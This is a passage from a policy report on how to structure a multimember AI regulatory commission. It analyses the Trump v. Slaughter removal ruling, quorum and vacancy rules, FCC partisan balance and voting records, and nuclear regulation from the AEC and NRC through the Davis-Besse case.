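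The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Roberts answered that the modern FTC plainly exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates businesses and decides cases against them, and files lawsuits on behalf of the United States.

Roberts also argued that protecting an agency from the President does not free it from politics, but often makes it more responsive to Congress. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the career of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal, but the law did not allow dismissal for that reason. One example can't show how common such appointments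 were, but it illustrates a weakness in removal protection, which shields captured commissioners as well as honest ones.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes their objections. The dissenters argued that no clause of the Constitution deals with dismissing these officers, that people in the founding period disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. They also predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which other officials had lost their protection.

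They also objected to the exception for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The majority in *Slaughter* traced that tradition to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. A new AI regulator would struggle to use the exception, since it would have no comparable history.

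The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It also did not decide how its ruling applies to specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or to "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders. The question about inferior officers matters to any commission that relies on a staff official with a fixed term to settle ties, because a president might be able to dismiss that official too.

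Kelliher concludes that members of any commission with even one of the FTC's three powers now presumably serve at will. An AI body that could issue binding rules or penalize developers would almost certainly be covered. A body that only tested models and reported the results might not be, because the majority distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Its members might be harder to dismiss, but they would have to rely on others to act on their findings. Private boards might also fall outside the ruling.

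### What Congress can still require

Congress can still decide which powers an agency has and what procedures it must follow, and the Senate can reject nominees. The Congressional Research Service suggests two further tools. A quorum requirement would let the Senate keep a commission from acting by refusing to confirm members. Under a supermajority requirement, the president's party would usually need at least one vote from outside the party. The Service warns that such rules could significantly impair an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all.

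Requiring four votes on a five-member commission creates a greater risk of gridlock now that presidents can dismiss members. Suppose three members belong to the president's party. If the president dismisses the other two, the remaining three cannot pass anything. The rule therefore prevents one party from acting alone, but it also lets the president stop the commission from acting at all by dismissing two members.

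In general, the number of dismissals needed to disable a commission equals the number of captured members needed to block a measure. On a five-member commission, that number is three if a decision needs three votes and two if it needs four. An industry may need years to capture two or three commissioners separately, but persuading one president to dismiss them could take much less time. Supermajority rules have therefore become a weaker defense against corrosive capture.

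Adding safeguards to existing agencies may be difficult. Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power, so Congress might need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. With a new AI regulator, Congress would have no powers to take back from the president and could write the safeguards into the founding statute. The president would still have to sign that statute, unless Congress could override a veto.

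Some of these safeguards may not survive in court. Kelliher argues that a president could challenge a fixed quorum as an undue limit on the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", on the grounds that a president should be able to dismiss members without disabling the agency. Kelliher expects that if a court agreed, the quorum would become a majority of the members in office, which he regards as the common-law rule. Bednar and Phillips found that authorities on public bodies disagree about that rule, and that corporate law counts every seat, including vacant ones. Striking down the statutory quorum might therefore change less than Kelliher expects.

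Bednar and Phillips draw the opposite conclusion from the same constitutional duty. They argue that if dismissing a member would leave an agency without a quorum, courts should forbid the dismissal until the Senate has confirmed a replacement. This would stop presidents from shutting down agencies whose laws they dislike, but still let them replace their opponents. The proposal predates *Slaughter* and now looks unlikely to succeed. The Court did not decide whether a dismissal can be blocked to preserve a quorum, but the majority put the removal power as far beyond Congress's control as the power to grant pardons.

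Kelliher also expects challenges to partisan-balance rules and to qualification requirements for members. These seem more vulnerable than quorum or voting rules because they limit whom the president may choose. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work. A president may not need to challenge a partisan-balance rule, since nothing requires the president to nominate anyone for the other party's seats.

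### Whether removal protection changed what agencies did

There is little direct evidence of how much statutory protection from dismissal matters, and comparing commissions with and without it could mislead. Bednar and Phillips found explicit protection at 27 of the 76 commissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the FEC had none, but Gorsuch observed that this had generally not prevented them from being independent. If presidents treated both groups as protected, there would be little difference between them even if protection mattered a great deal.

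Kelliher compares the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose members had removal protection, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose single head the president can dismiss. He writes that courts overturn the EPA's decisions more often, and he attributes FERC's better record to its habit of deciding cases on their merits. Kelliher, who once led FERC, gives no figures. The two agencies also differ in their number of leaders and the kinds of disputes they handle, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removal protection.

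Presidents already had considerable influence over commissions whose members were protected from dismissal, because they made appointments and chose the chair. In Datla and Revesz's view, independent agencies suffered from capture as much as others did, which suggests that protection did not prevent capture either. It probably mainly slowed changes of direction, since a new president had to wait for members' terms to end. That delay could preserve a sound safety policy or leave a captured majority in place for years.

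Researchers could use the period since January 2025 to study how commissioners voted on matters where the White House had taken a public position, and whether the same people voted differently once dismissal became a realistic threat. The comparison would have to account for members who left because they expected to be dismissed.

### Remedies for vacancies

The most common remedy lets members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives. Of the 76 commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, 58 allow this, 33 of them without a time limit. It is a simple way to prevent a routine expiry from closing a commission. But it reduces the pressure to make new appointments, and members can remain for many years. Weintraub stayed at the FEC for almost eighteen years after her term expired in 2007, until her dismissal.

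Letting members stay after their terms expire doesn't prevent vacancies when the President dismisses them or they choose to leave. The Merit Systems Protection Board member who retired in 2025 could have stayed for another year. Only three of the fifteen quorum losses came from expired terms.

Bednar and Phillips recommend the rule used at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Department of Energy. Members normally leave when their terms end, which keeps the seats turning over, but a member whose departure would break the quorum may stay as long as necessary. The board still lost its quorum in January 2025 because a member resigned.

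Another remedy is to let staff make some decisions. At least 33 commissions have explicit rules allowing them to delegate powers to staff, individual members or others. Commissions need to delegate before they lose their quorum, and they cannot use delegation to avoid a quorum rule altogether. In 2007 the National Labor Relations Board was about to fall to two members, although its statute requires three for a quorum. It delegated its powers to a group of three members, and two of them kept using those powers after the third left. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the two could not exercise the board's powers. Appeals courts have since allowed the board's staff to keep using powers the board delegated to them before it lost its quorum.

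Delegation suits routine work better than major policy. Staff can continue inspections and settle ordinary cases, but they may have no appointed commissioner supervising them, and the public may not know what powers staff have if the delegation is in an internal manual. Some statutes forbid commissions to delegate rulemaking. Bednar and Phillips would not allow any rulemaking without a quorum, because Congress gave that power to commissions so that several people would deliberate first.

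They are more willing to let individual cases proceed, and suggest that when a commission loses its quorum, its administrative judges' decisions should become final so that the losing side can go to court. The Merit Systems Protection Board built up a backlog of 3,800 cases between 2017 and 2022, and this rule would have let many of those employees proceed with their cases. But it would also give a party that had won before the judge a reason to hope the seats stayed empty.

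A temporary smaller quorum keeps decisions with appointed members. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three of its five members for a quorum, or two if only three are in office. If membership falls to two, those two can act for six months. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the chair and one other member can exercise the board's powers for up to a year. Either provision gives the president and Senate time to fill a seat, but two people can make important decisions in the meantime. The commission still loses its quorum if the period ends without an appointment.

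Presidents can also exploit the grace period. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's five members, and the provision let the other two continue as a quorum. Congress had written the provision after repeated quorum losses, but it also made deliberate dismissals less disruptive. A law could limit the smaller quorum to vacancies caused by death, resignation or an expired term. That would remove the advantage of dismissing members, but if a president dismissed them anyway, the commission might be unable to act.

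Bednar and Phillips suggest another condition that Congress could add to any quorum rule, under which a commission would have a quorum only if its current members came from at least two parties. Counting members in office, instead of those who attend, would stop one party from closing the commission by boycotting meetings. But that party's members could still close it by resigning together, and a president could close it by dismissing them all.

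Other measures are meant to keep seats filled. Four commissions have deadlines for filling vacancies, though none carries a meaningful penalty. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, the president has 180 days to nominate someone or give the Senate an explanation and a plan. Twenty commissions include officials who serve because they hold another post, such as Treasury secretary. Those seats rarely stay empty, since an acting secretary can take over, but most of these officials owe their main jobs to the president.

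Bednar and Phillips want Congress to require a majority of all seats for a quorum and a majority of those present for a decision, unless a more specific law applies. This would prevent one person from running a five-seat commission, but the commission could not act with fewer than three members. They accept this limit because Congress chose to have several people decide.

When an AI regulator loses its quorum, the harm depends on whether developers can release systems without its approval. If they can release them unless the regulator orders a stop, a president can end that control under a fixed quorum rule by leaving seats empty. If they need approval first, developers would have a strong reason to press for new appointments and to influence who gets them.

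## Seats divided by party: the Federal Communications Commission and the evidence on partisan balance

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet networks, and most uses of the radio spectrum. Its five members decide by simple majority, and no more than three may belong to one party. When every seat is full, one party normally has three votes and can act alone, so the FCC avoids the ties that the Federal Election Commission's six seats allow. The two minority members, however, cannot block anything and can only try to improve the majority's decisions or alert outsiders to bad ones.

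### What the party limit leaves open

Congress has used party limits since at least 1882, when it created a commission to enforce a ban on polygamists voting in Utah. More than half of federal multimember agencies now have them, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). These limits usually cap the number of seats one party can hold but do not reserve the rest for the opposition, although scholars sometimes describe them that way. On a five-member commission, a Republican president who has appointed three Republicans could fill the other two seats with independents or libertarians, or leave them empty.

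Between 1979 and 2014, presidents made 216 appointments to seats that the party limit barred their own party from filling. Only seven went to independents, at least five of whom had ties to the opposition.

The clearest manipulation of a party limit happened at the US Commission on Civil Rights, which has no regulatory power. No more than four of its eight members may belong to the same party. In 2003 and 2004 two Republican members re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. The Justice Department advised that only the members' party affiliation at the time of a new appointment mattered.

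A simpler way to skew a commission is to leave seats empty. Feinstein and Hemel warned that a president could quickly fill the seats for the president's own party and stall on the others.

### Whether presidents appoint real opponents

Scholars long suspected that presidents got around party limits by appointing friendly members of the other party. James Quello, a Democrat whom President Nixon put on the FCC, had given $1,100 to Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign. If such appointments were typical, the limits would affect only the commissioners' party labels.

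Feinstein and Hemel tested this on 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each person's politics from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. Donors average zero, with a standard deviation of one. For each president, they compared appointees from the president's party with those from the other party.

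| President | Average score, president's party | Average score, other party | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carter | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The gap in the table more than doubled between Carter and Obama. The distance between the president and his Republican appointees grew even more, from an average of about 0.6 points under Carter to about 2.5 under Obama, with the appointees more conservative in both cases. Part of that increase comes from Obama's score, which was well to the left of the Democrats he appointed, so the gap in the table is probably the better guide.

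Feinstein and Hemel think the main cause was a change in the available candidates. In the 1970s a Democratic president could still find qualified liberal Republicans, and a Republican president could find conservative Democrats. As the parties sorted by ideology, both groups shrank.

Senators do not seem to have forced presidents to choose real opponents, which is the other obvious explanation. The gap was no larger when the party opposing the president controlled the Senate. In November 2013, Senate Democrats changed the rules so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominees, which left Republicans unable to block Obama's choices. His appointees to the other party's seats did not become more liberal over the next year.

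Donations are an imperfect measure of what members do in office. A third of the FCC appointees in the data had given to candidates from both parties. Someone hoping for a seat might also donate to look loyal, though FCC members' donation patterns changed little after their appointment. Feinstein and Hemel also describe a study of FCC votes by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, which reached a similar conclusion. Ho estimated that the most conservative member was a Republican appointed by Clinton and that the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Republican presidents.

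A later example is Richard Glick, the lone dissenter from FERC's 2019 pricing rule. In *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, Feinstein and Hemel note that President Trump nominated Glick in 2017, when Glick was a lawyer for Senate Democrats.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that presidents who filled the other party's seats appointed real opponents. It is less clear that the statutes caused this. The National Labor Relations Board has no legal party limit, only a custom dating from the 1950s, and its appointees show a similar gap, though a president can disregard a custom more easily than a law. Feinstein and Hemel also did not study whether mixed membership changed what agencies decided.

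### How soon a new president gets a majority

Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long presidents from Harding to George W. Bush took to get a party majority on twelve commissions. Presidents who succeeded someone from the other party needed 13 to 14 months on average, compared with one or two for those who succeeded someone from their own party. Clinton and George W. Bush took about 20 months. Part of the delay arose because members of the other party tended to serve out more of their terms than members of the president's party did.

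Devins and Lewis expected to find that presidents gained control quickly and appointed opposition-party members who would side with them, but they found neither. They argue, however, that polarization also made members of the president's own party more reliable, so once that party gained the majority, the president had more influence over the commission than earlier presidents had.

Party limits help a new president gain a majority sooner. Without a limit, a two-term president could fill all five seats with allies, and a successor from the other party might need three terms to expire before gaining a majority. With a limit, the successor inherits at most three opponents, so replacing one of them can be enough. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that party limits may obstruct a new president less than critics suppose. A party limit at an AI regulator could therefore make safety policy follow presidential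 elections more closely. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president may also be able to replace members before their terms expire.

### How FCC commissioners vote

Most FCC votes are unanimous. Brown and Candeub (2010) examined more than 8,000 final orders from 1977 to 2003 in *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* and found little sign of constant party conflict. They estimated how often other members voted for an order that the chair supported, excluding a group of heavily lobbied disputes involving regional telephone companies.

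| Member | When the chair was from the same party | When the chair was from the other party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All members | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Andrew Barrett (Republican) | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Ervin Duggan (Democrat) | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Harold Furchtgott-Roth (Republican) | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| Benjamin Hooks (Democrat) | 79.0% | 73.2% |

Belonging to a different party from the chair lowered members' support by only 3.7 percentage points on average, while individual members differed by up to 23.8 points. Brown and Candeub conclude that personal factors, which might include career plans, political allies or contrariness, often matter more than party. Hooks left in July 1977, so his figures are based on only a few months of votes. With him excluded, Duggan and Furchtgott-Roth still differ by about 14 points under a chair from the other party.

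These figures probably understate how much party matters, because the averages give a routine licensing order the same weight as a rule for the whole internet. Deadlock rates that include approvals of meeting minutes have the same weakness. The data also leave out proposed rules and decisions by staff.

Dissents rose sharply after 1997. Brown and Candeub connect the increase to Senate leaders from each party starting to choose the nominees for their party's seats. They acknowledge that a major 1996 telecommunications law had also given commissioners more to disagree about. Their data end in 2003, before the FCC's longest partisan dispute.

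### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic equally, without blocking it, slowing it or charging websites for priority. The legal dispute has mostly been about whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate much like a telephone network, or an "information service", which it has less power to regulate.

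The FCC chose the first reading and adopted strict rules in February 2015, reversed itself in December 2017, and restored the rules in April 2024. Each vote was 3–2, with every Democrat for the rules and every Republican against them. The policy changed after each change of party in the White House, although two members of the other party took part in every decision.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules and most of the 2017 repeal. At the time, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati decided for itself that broadband was an information service and struck down the 2024 rules.

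Party balance produced neither compromise nor stability here. Some of the reversals may have reflected what voters chose, but the reversals also gave companies little reason to plan around any one set of rules. An AI commission could face the same cycle if its statute left a central question open, such as which models need approval. Congress could reduce that risk by answering the question itself, though a fixed definition might soon be out of date.

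### Thirty-two months at 2–2

The two minority members have little power on a full commission, but they can block any proposal if the majority loses a seat. In August 2020 President Trump withdrew the renomination of the Republican commissioner Michael O'Rielly, who had recently expressed doubts about government control of online speech. The Senate confirmed O'Rielly's replacement, Nathan Simington, that December, after Trump had lost the election. When the Republican chair left in January 2021, the commission was therefore tied two to two, whereas without Simington the Democrats would have had a two-to-one majority.

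President Biden waited until October 2021 to nominate a third Democrat, Gigi Sohn. She withdrew in March 2023 after three hearings and no floor vote, and blamed lobbyists for the cable and media industries. That is Sohn's account, and the president's delay and the narrow Senate majority also contributed. But the episode shows how an industry that wants a regulator to do less can benefit from an empty seat. Anna Gomez took the seat in September 2023, 32 months after the even split began, and the next month the FCC voted 3–2 to propose new net neutrality rules.

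The commission still got a lot done while it was evenly split. Its members voted unanimously to revoke China Telecom's permission to operate in the United States, to bar approvals of new Huawei and ZTE equipment, and to increase competition among internet providers in apartment buildings. But the split limited the FCC to measures that members of both parties would accept. Whether that counts as gridlock or moderation depends partly on how much harm the postponed decisions would have prevented.

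### Why the chair matters more than the majority

Unanimous votes result partly from the chair's control over the agenda. Brown and Candeub explain that FCC chairs bring forward the orders they support, so proposals that a chair opposes rarely appear in the voting record. Phillips cites a count of 9,279 FCC orders in which the chair dissented or withheld full agreement only 119 times, or 1.3%. The other members therefore probably have less control than the chair over which proposals reach a vote. The count doesn't prove that chairs get whatever they want, though, because a chair may have changed a draft to win votes.

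In 1950, Congress rejected President Truman's plan to put the FCC's chair in charge of managing the agency, partly because the plan might create what one senator called "one-man agencies". Regulated companies had also lobbied against the plans for the FCC and the Interstate Commerce Commission. The law now makes the FCC's chair its chief executive. *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions* (Phillips, 2024) reports that chairs have similar authority at 91% of regulatory commissions.

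Phillips argues that this authority mattered less when commissions made policy mainly by deciding individual cases, as a panel of judges does. A member who lost one case could be in the majority for the next. In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies turned to general rules, and courts began to demand long explanations of the evidence and the alternatives. Writing a rule that can survive in court now takes lawyers, economists and technical experts, who usually report to the chair. Other members often have one to five staff of their own, if they have any.

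Two competing proposals at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation illustrate the difference. One director offered a five-page plan that asked the staff to develop a way to monitor investors in banks. Another director, with the chair's support, offered a 26-page proposed rule ready for publication. Phillips thinks the agency's staff almost certainly wrote the proposed rule.

Control of the staff can also let a chair act without a vote. In February 2023, while the FCC was split 2–2, its media staff sent the investment firm Standard General's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna to an administrative judge for a hearing. The two Republican commissioners wanted the full commission to decide. The buyer's financing would have expired before the hearing ended, and the deal collapsed in May.

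In September 2025 the FCC's Republican chair, Brendan Carr, put public pressure on ABC by suggesting that the agency might act against its stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Two large station owners dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for several days, although the commissioners had not voted on anything.

A dominant chair can alienate members of both parties. Ho's *Measuring Agency Preferences* describes a 110-page report on Kevin Martin, a Republican who chaired the FCC until 2009. The Democratic majority staff of a House committee concluded that Martin's "heavy-handed, opaque, and non-collegial management style" had created distrust among all five commissioners. The report was not neutral, but the staff had reviewed several hundred thousand documents.

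### What minority members can still do

Minority members can publish dissents. Feinstein and Hemel compare these to fire alarms, because Congress and the courts cannot examine every decision but can look closely at those that a commissioner criticizes. A dissent can also give opponents arguments to use in court. In July 2025 the FCC voted 2–1 to approve Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS. Gomez's dissent put on the public record a detailed objection to conditions that gave the government influence over the network's news coverage.

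Alarms work only if members know what the agency is doing and someone responds. A chair may withhold information, and members of Congress from the chair's party may ignore a warning. Members may also hesitate to criticize the president who appointed them. Feinstein and Hemel cite evidence that Supreme Court justices side with the government more often while the president who appointed them is still in office, and suggest that commissioners might show similar loyalty. The threat of dismissal now gives commissioners another reason to be cautious.

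Partisan balance may also improve discussion. In experiments, like-minded people often become more extreme after talking to each other, while contact with opposing views can moderate them. Most of these experiments involved students or mock juries, though, and commissioners already hear opposing arguments from lawyers and lobbyists. The net neutrality votes suggest that discussion does little when members arrive with firm positions. It might help more with questions on which the parties have not yet taken sides, which could include many technical questions about AI.

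Minority members can sometimes cause delay too. They can stay on for a while after their terms expire, and their allies in the Senate can hold up other nominees. If the commission is short of members, minority members may be able to deny it a quorum.

Reformers have proposed giving members other than the chair more power. Feinstein and Zaring suggest letting them put items on the agenda and offering deferred pay to reward long service. Phillips recommends larger personal staffs and a chair chosen without the president's involvement. For an AI commission, the most useful change might be to let any two members direct staff to draft a proposal and then force a vote on it. A minority could then influence the agenda without deciding the outcome.

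### The FCC in 2025 and 2026

Carr became chair in January 2025. After several commissioners left and Olivia Trusty joined that June, the FCC had two Republicans, Carr and Trusty, and one Democrat, Gomez. In August 2026 President Trump chose Danielle Thumann Severs, a senior adviser to Carr, for one of the two open seats, as Coats (2026) reported in *Carr Aide Thumann Severs Gets FCC Commissioner Nomination*. He left the other, traditionally a Democratic seat, empty. Gomez's term had expired that June, and he had not renominated her.

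Democrats asked for the customary pairing, in which the Senate confirms nominees from both parties together. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) lists their requests, which began with Trusty's nomination in April 2025. Senator Amy Klobuchar said then that she probably would not vote for Trusty without progress on a Democratic nominee. The Senate confirmed Trusty anyway. At Severs's hearing in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey said the Senate should confirm Severs only if it also confirmed Gomez and filled the other Democratic seat.

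These requests have little force because a simple majority can confirm a nominee. Feinstein and Hemel found that senators' blocking power made little difference, but they studied a period when presidents were still filling the other party's seats. Their finding may not apply to a president who would rather leave those seats empty.

The FCC's quorum is three, so Gomez could in principle stop the current commission from acting by not taking part. Adding Severs would give the commission three Republicans, who could act without Gomez. If she then left or the president dismissed her, the FCC would have members from only one party.

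In *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden argued that courts might overturn partisan decisions by an all-Republican commission. The statute limits each party to the smallest number of seats that makes a majority of the "full membership". If that means all five seats, three Republicans and two vacancies would comply, but if it means only the members in office, a three-member commission could have at most two Republicans. The first reading seems more natural, but the second better serves the purpose of the rule. In 2018, Feinstein and Hemel knew of no one who had asked a court to overturn an agency's decision because too many of the agency's members belonged to one party.

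In December 2025 Carr also told senators that the FCC was not formally an independent agency, and the same day the FCC removed the word "independent" from a description of itself on its website. He had a legal argument, since the Communications Act never expressly protected commissioners from dismissal. But AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* treats independence as a matter of degree that also depends on features such as fixed terms and court review. By that standard the FCC still has some legal independence, though its chair may choose not to use it.

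### Whether industry has captured the FCC

In *Captured Agency* (2015), published by Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, the journalist Norm Alster argued that the industries the FCC regulates dominate it. Much of his case was about people who moved between the agency and industry. Tom Wheeler, the Democratic chair at the time, had led the main trade associations for cable and wireless companies. Michael Powell, a former Republican chair, was leading the cable association. Meredith Attwell Baker, a Republican commissioner, voted in January 2011 to approve Comcast's takeover of NBC Universal and announced four months later that she was joining Comcast.

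These careers show that companies had access to the FCC and that commissioners could expect well-paid jobs in industry, but not that the FCC's decisions served industry at the public's expense, which Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires. Wheeler, the most obvious counterexample, led the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules, which the cable and wireless companies he had once represented strongly opposed. People who have worked in an industry may also understand it better, and a ban on hiring them could leave a regulator dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

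Alster also accused the FCC of neglecting possible health effects of wireless radiation. This is a weaker argument for capture, because scientists have not established that exposure within the FCC's limits causes harm. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC had failed to explain adequately why it was keeping its old limits, but the court did not find that the limits were unsafe or that industry influence explained the decision.

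Capture is also hard to establish because the FCC regulates companies with opposing interests. Internet providers fought the net neutrality rules, while Netflix and other online companies supported them. In the telephone disputes that Brown and Candeub set aside, AT&T and MCI opposed Verizon and SBC. Almost any decision would have benefited some large company. The evidence supports concern about industry influence on particular decisions, but it does not establish that one industry has captured the whole agency.

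### Why party balance may do little about capture

A party limit helps against capture only if members of different parties have different relationships with the industry. The Comcast vote suggests that they may not. The FCC approved the takeover 4–1, with two Democrats joining the two Republicans and only Michael Copps, a Democrat, dissenting. Approval may have been the right decision, since the FCC attached many conditions, but the commissioners did not split along party lines over the interests of a very large company.

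Suppose the industry has captured the three members of the majority, and each of the two minority members has an independent 30% chance of being captured too. The chance that at least one minority member remains free to object is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the two minority members are always captured together or not at all, the chance falls to 70%. If the pressures that captured the majority also capture the minority, nobody is left to object. The 30% is again only an illustration, but the example shows why the benefit of a second party depends on how separate the influences on its members are.

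Commissioners from both parties may have worked at the same law firms, met the same lobbyists and hoped for jobs at the same companies. At an AI commission, they might also agree that American developers must stay ahead of Chinese ones, and so give similar weight to a company's warning that a safety test would slow it down. In that case, adding members from a second party would do less to prevent capture than adding members from a different professional background. A limit on seats per party would still be useful if a president tried to punish a developer for its politics, since members from the other party would have a clear reason to object publicly.

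## Jurisdiction: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the choice between one industry and many

The companies that the FCC regulates often want opposite things from it. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members license reactors and can order them to shut down, deals mainly with one industry. Critics accuse it both of serving that industry and of making it almost impossible to build a reactor. An AI commission could face both complaints, since it would oversee a small number of companies whose technology few outsiders understand.

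### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Until 1975 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), regulation received only $9 million of the AEC's $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969. Regulation's share rose from 3.8% to 14% in 1974, but the committee still considered the regulatory side "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

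The NRC's own history of the period shows how the two jobs could conflict. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho used an electrically heated core nine inches long to simulate a reactor losing its cooling water. About 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict that emergency cooling would work. They did not prove that it would fail in a power plant, because a real core is twelve feet long and the model differed in other ways too.

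The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Utilities were pressing it to issue licenses faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. The AEC had already moved money from safety research on existing designs to breeder projects. It also opposed bills that would have let it regulate the hot water nuclear plants released into rivers, unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise lose customers.

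The AEC did sometimes overrule the industry. In June 1971 it proposed design goals that would in effect cut the permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, despite protests from companies. It had also tried to separate its two jobs internally by giving them to different officials in 1961 and moving the regulators to a different location in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

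The NRC's *Our History* notes that supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should regulate and promote it. Critics wanted stricter regulation, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could license plants faster. In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the two jobs, and the NRC opened the following January. Promotion went to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

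### What the split changed

The split gave nuclear regulators the final say on safety. Nobody at the NRC had to weigh a safety rule against the breeder program. The Senate committee also wanted the regulator to have its own research staff, so it would not depend entirely on scientists from the agency promoting the technology.

But nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory division, and they dealt with the same companies. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the accident found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given priority to overall safety. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency still seemed designed to nurture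 a growing industry.

In 1980, GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, also told Congress that the agency's commissioners had failed to direct nuclear regulation. It recommended making the chair the chief executive in practice as well as in name. A reorganization that year gave the chair more power. Three decades later, control over the budget and staff helped Gregory Jaczko, then the chair, stop the Yucca Mountain review.

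Separating promotion from regulation removed one conflict of interest, but not the staff's habits or the industry's influence. It is hard to say how much safer the separation made nuclear power, because the AEC's last years and the NRC's first differ in too many other ways, including the number and size of the plants.

### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

The best-documented accusation that the NRC put a company's interests first concerns Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in tubes on top of a reactor elsewhere, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, so Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March, when the plant would have to stop for refueling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the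 end of December, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

During the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's six-inch-thick steel head. Leaking boric acid had eaten down to a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

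The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay resulted "in large part" from a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Bell also thought the staff had come to expect absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal standard was only whether they had reasonable assurance of safety.

Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for a unanimous commission that most of the findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve 2003). He argued that the original request had allowed a later date if a company could justify one. He said the staff experts had all agreed that the cracks posed no significant danger before February 16, and that the cracks later found were within the range the staff had predicted. He also said that nobody at the NRC who approved the delay knew about the corrosion. He accepted only that the staff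 should have documented their reasons earlier and understood FirstEnergy's temporary safety measures better.

GAO's investigation weakens that defense. Its auditors found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, so the staff had borrowed guidance meant for license changes and had not always followed it. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's estimate was above the level it normally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was unbalanced.

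The delay lasted less than seven weeks, while the corrosion had probably developed over several years, so the greater failure was missing the corrosion. That looks more like misplaced trust than favoritism. Inspectors had seen boric acid deposits but did not recognize what they meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition.

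By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Davis-Besse is a plausible example of weak capture in a single decision, because the company asked for a delay and got one based on a risk estimate that should have worried the staff. The case does not show a consistent pattern. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) had claimed that there was one, and that the NRC let serious safety problems go unfixed for years. But slow repairs could also reflect a small staff or honest doubt about the risk, so the length of the delays alone cannot establish who caused them.

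### A regulator that lives on fees

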